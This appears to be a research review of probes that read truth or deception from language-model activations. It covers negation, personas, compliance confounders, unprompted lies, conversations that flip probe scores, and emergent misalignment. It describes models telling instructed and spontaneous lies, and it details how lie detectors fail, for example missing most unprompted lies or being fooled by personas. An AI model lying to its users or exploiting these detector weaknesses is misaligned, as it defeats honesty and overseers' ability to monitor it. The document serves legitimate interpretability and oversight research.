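A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact exactly when it was wrong about the plain version, so at layer 56 it would score about 18% on negated facts. We would expect a probe for truth to score 82%. The actual score is 37%, so the probe seems to respond to a mixture of truth and a feature that ignores negation. *Truth is Universal* later proposed a fix that separates the direction that flips under negation from the one that doesn't.

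Levinstein and Herrmann relied more on the probes they trained with some negated examples. Since even these did poorly, they concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. But this is a weak test of what a probe could learn from a better training set. To train the probes they tested on negated facts, they added 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 plain statements, so only about 3% of the training data was negated. The training data also included the plain version of every negated fact in the test, and a probe that had memorized those would tend to get their negations wrong.

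Levinstein and Herrmann's broader worry, which doesn't depend on negation, is that a probe may learn a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. Similarly, a classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognize the background, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. They list features a probe could learn instead of truth, such as whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Better datasets can rule out some of these, but researchers can only label statements on which people agree, so the training data will never contain the cases needed to rule out the rest. Wrong labels make the problem worse. The scientific facts dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. On such a statement, a probe for textbook claims would outscore a probe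 for truth.

Training probes without labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs made of a statement and its negation. These had very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The probes on the last layer gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect the negation. Subtracting each group's average activation is supposed to prevent this, but these probes had a hidden layer, so they could tell the groups apart by the shape of their distributions even if the averages were equal.

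### Statements that look less like training text

A negated sentence means something different from the original. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, mostly made changes that keep the meaning. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and questions from three benchmarks, and they altered them in several ways:

- one to five typing errors at random positions
- stray punctuation marks, at intervals ranging from 25 characters down to 5
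- the inverted word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character
- machine translation into French or Spanish

They also negated the statements and reversed the labels to match.

To measure how far an altered statement was from ordinary training text, they used perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token easy to predict. For a statement with N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)].

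If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Statements tended to have lower perplexity when their six-token sequences were more common in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, they trained new probes on each altered dataset. A probe trained on clean sentences could fail on misspelled ones even if the model understood them. If a probe trained on misspelled sentences also fails, the activations it reads probably don't separate true from false well.

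With Llama-3.1-8B, three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true-false statements: a linear probe, a network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a method that shows the model six examples, asks it whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. All three got worse as perplexity rose. The pattern was similar for most of the ten models, and it also held for benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is fragile, because how models represent truth depends on familiar wording.

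### Whether the knowledge or the probe is fragile

Another reading is that the model still represents whether the altered statement is true, but the probe no longer detects it. Retraining doesn't rule this out, because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe on the original statements, kept that layer for the altered ones, and read only the final token. A model might need a few more layers to process a misspelled sentence, or it might store the result at a different token.

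The model's own answers provide a check, since they don't depend on a choice of layer or token. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity for each method. A more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

| Model and data | Slope for the neural-network probe | Slope for asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, true-false statements | −0.43 | −0.64 |
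| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU exam questions | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, true-false statements | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU exam questions | −5.30 | −0.92 |

In the 8B model, the answers declined at least as fast as the probe, which supports the view that the model's knowledge of the facts was degrading. In the 70B model, the probe declined four to six times as fast as the answers. A model that can still judge an altered statement must have the information somewhere in its activations, so the probe probably accounts for much of the largest model's apparent fragility. The comparison is rough because a method that starts with a lower AUROC has less room to decline, which is why Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes. The nearly flat slopes for Gemma 3 need similar caution, since several slopes for its linear probe are exactly zero,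 as they would be if the probe had been at chance from the start.

Some alterations may also remove the information from the text. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" has 26 characters, and five random errors could make the name of the city or the country unrecognizable. If a person couldn't judge whether the garbled sentence was true, that wouldn't show that their knowledge of geography was fragile. Translation avoids this problem to some extent, and it lowered AUROC markedly without raising perplexity. Unless the translations contained many errors, this is evidence of a weakness in how the 8B model represents facts across languages. Distance from training text, as measured by perplexity, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

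The retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on plain ones, so Haller and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the trained probe rather than the model. This explanation is right but incomplete, because every sentence in their negated dataset was negated. A probe could detect whether each sentence would be true without the "not" and reverse its answer, even if the model had not worked out what the negation does. The model itself did worse on negated statements when Haller and colleagues asked it directly. Their result shows that the activations contain enough information to classify negated sentences, but not that the model represents truth in the same way in negated and plain sentences.

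### Falsehoods told in character

In a conversation, activations also reflect the instructions a model has received and the role it is playing. To test whether probes track these instead of truth, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models' roles included 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing, a medieval physician, an astronomer who puts the Earth at the center of the universe, and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, who is asked whether a state announcement could make two plus two equal five.

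The personas come from short system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which describe the character without telling the model how to answer. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. The first author checked these questions by hand.

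They ran eight earlier probes on this dataset, one of them in two versions. When they scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer in this test follows the assistant prompt, and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe that detected only the phrase "staunch conspiracy theorist", and nothing about the Moon, would score very well. The training data for several of the probes have the same defect, because researchers produced the true and false answers by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest.

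The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing both answers after the persona prompt, as if the model had given each in character. The conspiracy theorist now says in one conversation that the landing was real and in another that the government faked it. Because the prompt is identical in both, the probe can distinguish the two conversations only by the answer.

This changed the results considerably. One of the probes, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), reads the activations at the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", which follows each answer. In Cooney's own tests on models trained to conceal a belief, all the detectors based on activations or output probabilities got much worse, but this probe retained more signal than the others. On the persona dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, well below chance.

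Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether the probe was confused simply because true answers are out of place coming from a conspiracy theorist. They placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the one that doesn't fit, and the same probe scored 0.991. An out-of-place answer therefore harms the probe when it is the true answer, but not in general.

### Setting truth against its correlates

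Under a shared persona, the true answer is unlikely, contrary to what the character believes, and inconsistent with the instruction to play that character. Any of these three properties could explain why a probe fails. The researchers built a separate test for each, in which the true answer always has the property that normally goes with falsehood.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model gets a question such as whether 11 is a prime number. The model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in all 100 pairs, whereas in the original persona data the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. However, each quiz question comes with a note stating the correct answer, so a probe could also pass by checking whether the answer matches the note.

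For persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt states that this only describes her view and that the reply may contradict it. A probe for the character's beliefs should give 13 a higher score than 42.

In one prompt from the compliance test, the instruction is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts require parentheses, so the shape of the brackets doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that probes would fail to distinguish truth from compliance, because developers train chat models to be honest and lying is therefore a kind of noncompliance.

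The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for most of the probes, which are named after their training data. DolusChat is a large collection of prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
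| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-plays with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

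Every earlier probe fails at least one test, and all but one score below chance on the compliance test. The exception contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its high compliance score doesn't show that it is a good probe, because it gets every pair wrong on the persona belief test.

As in the toy model with two features, a probe can score near zero on compliance and still give truth a substantial weight. The scores show only that obedience outweighs truth when the two conflict.

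The source of this preference is less clear. For the chat version of the simple facts, the training data are an obvious possible source, because the user asks the model to state a fact and every false statement disobeys that request. But the probe trained on the plain-text version, which contains no request, does even worse on the compliance test. This fits the suggestion that chat models represent falsehood and disobedience similarly, whatever the probe's training data.

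### Training on answers that disobey

If truth and obedience coincide in the training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples where they don't. Von Klinski and colleagues started with the simple facts in a chat, both plain and negated, and added questions with instructions that require the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt tells the model always to say "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both possible replies, with "Yes" labeled true, even though it disobeys the instruction, and "No" labeled false.

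Such questions make up a third of the training data. The required answer receives more than 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two options, so truth and likelihood also conflict in these examples. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression.

The toy model helps show why a third might be enough. Suppose true statements count as obedient in the other two thirds of the data. Obedience then matches truth in two cases out of three, a correlation of 1/3. A difference-in-means probe would still reverse if obedience had more than three times the variance of truth. Logistic regression can do better, because truth predicts the labels of the added examples correctly and obedience doesn't. The researcher can therefore leave some correlation in the data, but needs to include enough exceptions to it.

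The new probe scored 0.976 under a shared persona, the best result on Llama. The researchers also tested intermediate versions, which show that the added examples account for only part of the improvement over the plain-text probe:

| Version of the probe | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain text, read at the marker that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
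| The same facts in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With the disobedient answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain under a shared persona comes from reading a different token. Adding the disobedient answers then removes almost four fifths of the remaining ranking errors, and it is the only change that fixes the failure on the compliance test. The last version uses the same topics as the others, so the improvement doesn't come from a wider range of facts.

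### Confounders that remain

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weak evidence of how the probe would do against an unfamiliar confounder, since it was trained on data in which truth conflicts with these same two features. von Klinski and colleagues write that the result "should not come as a big surprise". The persona-belief test is somewhat more informative, because the score rose from 0.791 to 1.000 even though no training example describes a character's private opinion. The shared-persona test also uses new topics and much longer answers, although the true answer again goes against the prompt.

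Results on the other models suggest that the list of confounders is incomplete. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three tests, with AUROCs of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but scores only 0.171 under a shared persona. Some factor other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance with a format must be causing this failure, and nobody has identified it.

Probes that do badly on one of the three tests can also score well under a shared persona. One early probe uses only the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". On Gemma 4 it scores 0.916 under a shared persona, although it is almost completely reversed on persona belief. On Llama, the DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score and one of the best scores under a shared persona. Across the nine earlier versions tested on Llama, the shared-persona score has a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 with each of the three tests.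 Nine is a small number, but if the three confounders explained most of the failures, we would expect some relation. The activations may represent obeying a rule about brackets differently from staying in character.

So the best evidence that these confounders matter comes from comparing versions of one probe. Adding the disobedient answers improved its performance under a shared persona, but the comparison doesn't show which aspect of the added examples caused the improvement.

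On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe beats the new probe under a shared persona, 0.934 to 0.900. The new probe also has trouble with fictional characters. Its lowest scores under a shared persona on Llama (0.892) and Gemma 3 (0.693) are for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds so fully and consistently that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. Each conversation in the persona dataset is a single question and answer, so the results don't show what happens when a model drifts into a role over a long conversation.

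### Lies told without an instruction

Many of these training sets contain lies that researchers ordered or set up using an instruction or a role. A probe might detect the instruction or role instead of the lie, and so miss lies that the model tells unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with pooled AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on DolusChat flagged only 9% and 2% of the lies that two Llama models told without an instruction to lie. The paper cautions that these lies are subtle, often misleading by omission or euphemism, and that missing them is not strong evidence that the detector is broken. The pooled AUROCs stayed high despite these misses because unprompted lies made up only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive responses and 4% of the larger model's.

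In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of about 0.9 on spontaneous ones, so the two kinds evidently have a good deal in common. Probes trained on spontaneous lies did better on instructed ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. We would expect this if instructed lies contain most of what marks a spontaneous lie, plus extra clues that a probe can come to depend on. Spontaneous lies would then be better training data, but they are harder to collect. In the test data of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the larger model told only 122 spontaneous lies, compared with about 2,800 instructed ones.

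## The case that probes report what the current speaker treats as true

Several of these failures involved a speaker or an opinion other than the assistant's own. Some of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested ranked wrong answers above right ones when the model played a misinformed character, and label-free probes followed Alice's opinion when the prompt stated it. These failures may have a common cause. A model predicts text better if it represents what the author believes, so a probe trained on neutral statements might detect the current speaker's view, which matches the facts only when the speaker is well informed.

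A model might represent both the truth and the current speaker's view, so that a probe could pick up either. Or it might represent only the speaker's view, in which case better training data would not help a probe find the truth.

### Language models as role-players

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known statement of the idea behind this view. A chatbot combines a model that continues text with a prompt that sets up a dialogue and describes one of the participants. The model then produces what that participant would plausibly say. It maintains a set of many possible characters and narrows that set as the conversation proceeds.

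They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. Someone asks the model to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the person then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never had a particular object in mind.

Shanahan and colleagues treat factual errors in the same way. Suppose a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. They deny that the model literally believes this, and prefer to say that it is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe it. In their view, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, has no authentic voice of its own, so a user who gets it to drop its polite manner has only found another character.

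If this is right, a probe could at best report what some character believes. The paper does not draw that conclusion, because it takes no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. It also concerns base models, and accepts that fine-tuning a model into an assistant may blur the distinction between the model and the characters it plays. Its account gives a reason to look for features tied to the speaker, but does not show that such features exist.

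*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that models group authors who share features into personas, and that these personas help them distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, a model might learn that texts written like an encyclopedia are usually right, and apply this to a topic on which it has seen no encyclopedia article. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could then partly represent what kind of author is writing.

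### Premises earlier in the text

Probe scores depend on the surrounding text even when no character is involved. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before the statements they tested. One of their school science questions asks in which month New York has its shortest period of daylight. One premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the final line gives either "June" or "December" as the correct answer. Other versions label the premises incorrect, replace them with unrelated ones, or scramble them into random characters.

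A model could respond to a premise in two ways. It could accept whatever the text asserts, so that calling a premise incorrect would remove its support for the answer. Or it could rely on its own assessment of the premise and ignore what the text says about it, in which case the two versions should have the same effect. These are the average probabilities that logistic regression probes gave to answers on Llama-2-7B:

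| Probe trained on | Right answer, premises called correct | Right answer, premises called incorrect | Wrong answer, premises called incorrect | Wrong answer, premises called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Questions with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The probability of a right answer drops by 0.19 or more when the text denies the facts that support it. The probes therefore partly detect what follows from the text, even when trained on questions without premises. This need not be a fault, since a reader who trusts the text should also revise their beliefs to fit it.

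However, the probes also respond to text that has no bearing on the answer. For the probe trained without premises, random characters moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, respectively. So some of what looks like sensitivity to the speaker's claims may be sensitivity to any change in the text.

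Two further results fit the speaker account better. Schouten and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo-7B with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The later layers of the fine-tuned version depended more on whether the text asserted or denied a premise, as if the model had learned to treat earlier statements as true even where it would otherwise have classed them as false. In Llama-2-13B, they also shifted the activations of premises along the probe's direction. Moving an asserted premise toward "false" lowered the scores of statements that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of statements that contradicted it. The model therefore seems to use something close to this direction to infer what follows from a text.

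### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a probe's scores from turn to turn, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer, and appended each question to a conversation twice, once with each answer. The probe is a logistic regression that reads the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn. They first trained it on general questions with no conversation before them, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

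They summarize the results in a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

with the sum taken over all questions. Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the probe favors wrong answers overall. A conversation that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

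In their first conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the model replies that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Within these three turns, the probe's margin on new science questions went from positive to negative. A second probe, trained to separate ethical from unethical answers, also reversed.

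Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They don't conclude that the model had changed its assessment of the facts. To correct the probe, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to its training data, still labeled by the real facts. Fitting this data requires a direction that separates true answers from false ones whether or not the model is playing opposite day.

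They then replayed two longer conversations to the model, as though it had taken part in them. One, from an earlier publication, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The refitted probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones on general questions. On questions about the topic of each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern:

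| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

On opposite day, the speaker knows the right answers but gives wrong ones as part of a game, while in the chakras conversation, the speaker sincerely holds the strange views. The speaker account therefore predicts that a truth probe will stay correct on opposite day and reverse on chakras, as the refitted probe did.

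A simpler explanation is that the probe still tracks which answer the model would give, with an exception for opposite day that it learned from the added examples. The table does not rule this out, since the probe and the model's answers failed on the same topics. To test this, the experiment would need a situation, absent from the training data, in which the speaker knowingly says something false.

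### Roles, stories and corrections

Other experiments by Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the probe's scores depend on the role the model is playing or only on the words in the conversation. In one, a model plays both sides of an argument between two copies of itself about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swing back and forth with the side the model is playing. Since the whole argument stays in the context, the accumulated text alone can't explain the swings. Recency still could, because the latest message always argues for the side the model has just played.

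Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. After the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, the scores for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model in the experiment, had a somewhat larger effect. A narrator who tells an openly fictional story doesn't take it to be true, so this also fits the speaker account. But the stories differ from the conversations in other ways too, such as coming in a single reply instead of returning to their claims over many turns.

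The changes are also easy to undo. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks the model to review its answers. After the model criticized its earlier answers, the scores on chakras moved most of the way back, though the margin did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions shrank, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly. The researchers conclude from such quick changes that the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs in any deeper sense. Murray Shanahan co-wrote both this paper and the one on role-play.

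The direction's effect on output can change too. At the token before the answer, one direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes", and pushing the model's activations along it normally makes "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely for questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still had roughly its usual effect, so the reversal isn't a general result of long conversations.

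CCS probes did worse than the label-trained probe. Of 100 CCS probes, 70 classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly when there was no conversation. After a conversation, many of those 70 fell below chance even on general questions, where the label-trained probe had stayed accurate. This suggests that part of the instability comes from the probe rather than the model.

The evidence covers few conversations because each needs its own set of questions. The researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, because that model got just 52% of the consciousness questions right to begin with.

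### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to lie also changes the speaker from an honest assistant to a dishonest one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under an honest, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of plain statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B, however, was still right 92% of the time under the deceptive instruction.

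The probes read the token just before the model's answer and accurately predicted the "True" or "False" that each of the three instructions called for. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the model retains the factual information when instructed to lie, and that later layers switch the answer.

The probes can't establish this, though it may be true. The researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe that predicts it well could be reading the truth and reversing it, or reading the planned lie. A better test would train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it under the deceptive one. If the probe still gave the correct answer, it would be reading the truth, and if its answer reversed, it would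 be reading the planned output.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The average features were almost the same under the honest and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Under the deceptive instruction they changed sharply, mostly between layers 10 and 16 of the Llama model. A few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction.

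The paper describes this as a reorientation of the truth axis, but the averages include both true and false statements. If true and false statements swapped features, the average over a balanced dataset would not change. The measured change must therefore reflect something else, most likely that the model represents the instruction to deceive. It could still help detect instructed lies, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the speaker's view in place of the truth.

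### Models trained to make errors for one character

The Alice and Bob models are the best evidence against the strong version of the speaker account. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on 12 tasks, which gave 96 models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Bob's errors follow rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he judges film or product reviews by looking for words from a list of positive words instead of by their overall sentiment.

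They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. To measure how much of the truth a probe recovers, they used the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's own answers in his contexts. Both probes use the last layer and are scored against the truth. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. On questions that were also harder than any in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87.

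The activations thus still encode the right answer when Bob is speaking. A probe trained with correct labels directly on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so almost no information had been lost. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and tested in Alice's contexts didn't follow the model's output either. The models apparently represent both the right answer and Bob's answer, whichever character is present. This supports the mild version of the speaker account.

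The choice of layer makes a large difference. Probes on middle layers generally tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe, tested on the kind of data it was trained on, exceeds an AUROC of 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. A researcher can apply this rule using only Alice's prompts.

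Label-free probes did worse when trained on both characters. CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions and rarely switched to Bob's answers. When it was trained on all the questions for both characters, which is how a label-free method is meant to be used, it recovered only 15%, and its AUROC fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. The gap recovered by PCA on contrast pairs fell from 54% to 36%. A likely reason is that mixing the two characters makes the difference between them a prominent feature. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing from working without labels.

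Varying the prompt wording had a similar effect. When ten or more templates replaced a single one, the share that CCS recovered on Mistral-7B fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Putting the same varied text inside a standard question about whether the statement is factually correct raised the CCS share back to 52%.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent model that uses a compressed summary of the preceding text instead of every earlier token. Probes trained on Alice's prompts again predicted the correct answers on Bob's, so the separation of truth from output doesn't depend on one type of network. The label-free probes again did worse when trained on both characters.

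The probes' scores can also be used to detect a change of speaker. Mallen and colleagues collected the scores from every layer and measured how far each new example's scores were from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. The best detector, built without any of Bob's examples, distinguished them from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

### Darwin, the aether and emergent misalignment

Unlike Bob, an artificial character with mechanical errors, the characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) have a worldview. Models played ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the paper compares false claims the character would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would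 have agreed that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. Since both sets are false, a probe for truth should rate them equally low, while a probe for the speaker's view should separate them.

The researchers created the characters using system prompts, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, a more thorough procedure that trains a model on a written constitution for the character and then on the character's descriptions of itself.

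For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment. This is a side effect in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics. The probes' scores are on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Two behavioral tests show how firmly a model holds to a false claim: whether it defends the claim when the user says that many experts disagree, and whether it relies on the claim in answering a further question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

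| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A judge model found that 98% of the fine-tuned models' answers to questions about identity were in character. But probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character would also have accepted. When challenged, the models usually withdrew the false claims, often while still speaking as the character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, and that emergent misalignment changes something closer to the model's own view of the world.

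The comparison exaggerates the difference. The figure of 0.05 covers all of a character's false beliefs, while 0.28 comes from the two most affected of 13 categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Scores in the neutral categories hardly changed. The statements of praise, such as that Stalin was a great leader, are also partly value judgments, so a higher score may indicate approval. But the difference is probably real. It remained when the researchers gave character models the same amount of training as the misaligned ones, and when they used the original model's probe throughout.

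The character's view did have some effect on the probe. Taking on a role lowered the probe's scores for false claims, but less so for those the character would accept. At layer 56 this held for all 15 characters, whether the role came from a system prompt or fine-tuning. The character's false beliefs therefore score above other falsehoods mainly because the other falsehoods dropped further, and they still score below true statements.

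Some of the control experiments are hard to interpret because they use layer 30. The researchers trained their probes on plain text, and they found that probes at layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model can't tell true statements from false ones in chat format. Probes at layer 56 can, with an AUROC of 0.92.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a linear probe to separate false claims that a character would accept from those it would reject, and it was 95% accurate. The activations therefore contain information about what people of an era believed, but the probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Only Open Character Training clearly brought truth and the character's beliefs together. On the 70B model, it also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected, and the rate at which the model denied modern facts rose by 37.5 percentage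 points. The scores fell only with probes retrained on the new model, not with the original probe.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with the clearest results differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Mallen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the character | A conversation | Fine-tuning, with a name in the prompt | Prompts or fine-tuning |
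| What the probe judges | An answer in the assistant's turn | An answer to a question | A statement in the user's turn |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" | Last token of the prompt, or the answer | Last token of the statement |
| Claims | Topics of the conversation | Sums, reviews, facts about cities and others | Beliefs of a historical era |
| Does the probe follow the character? | Yes, on those topics | Mostly no, in middle layers | Only slightly |

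Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results don't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn instead of the user's. This is evidence against explaining the difference from the Gemma results by the position of the statement. Position could have mattered because a claim in the user's turn belongs to the user, so a probe for the speaker's view wouldn't be expected to track Darwin's, while in Gemma's conversations the answer belongs to the character.

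The token a probe reads doesn't determine whether it follows the speaker or the truth either. A bare "Yes" has no content apart from the question and conversation before it, so its activation might largely reflect how well it fits them, whereas a full statement gives the model something to assess at its last token. But the most successful probe on the Alice and Bob models also reads the answer token, and it still tracked the truth.

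How the character came about probably matters more. The Alice and Bob models learned from both characters at once, often on the same kind of question, which would favor computing both answers and choosing between them late. For Bob's sums, a model even needs the right answer to determine which wrong one to accept. This need can't be the whole reason, because probes did equally well on reviews, where a model can count positive words without judging sentiment. But the results by layer support a late choice, since the probes tracked the truth in the middle layers and became less predictable later. In Gemma, by contrast, the reversal was already present at the first layers where the probe could separate true answers from false ones, about a third of the way through the network. A conversation thus seems to affect the model's assessment itself, or something that the probe can't distinguish from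 it.

A long conversation alone is not enough to make the probe inaccurate. The 32 biographical exchanges that Sturgeon and colleagues used are also long, and the model answers in the first person throughout, but they cover the character's life rather than the scientific claims that the researchers tested. In Gemma's conversations too, the probe stayed accurate on facts that nobody had discussed. The two sets of results therefore agree on claims that the conversation didn't cover and conflict only on claims that the character repeatedly asserted.

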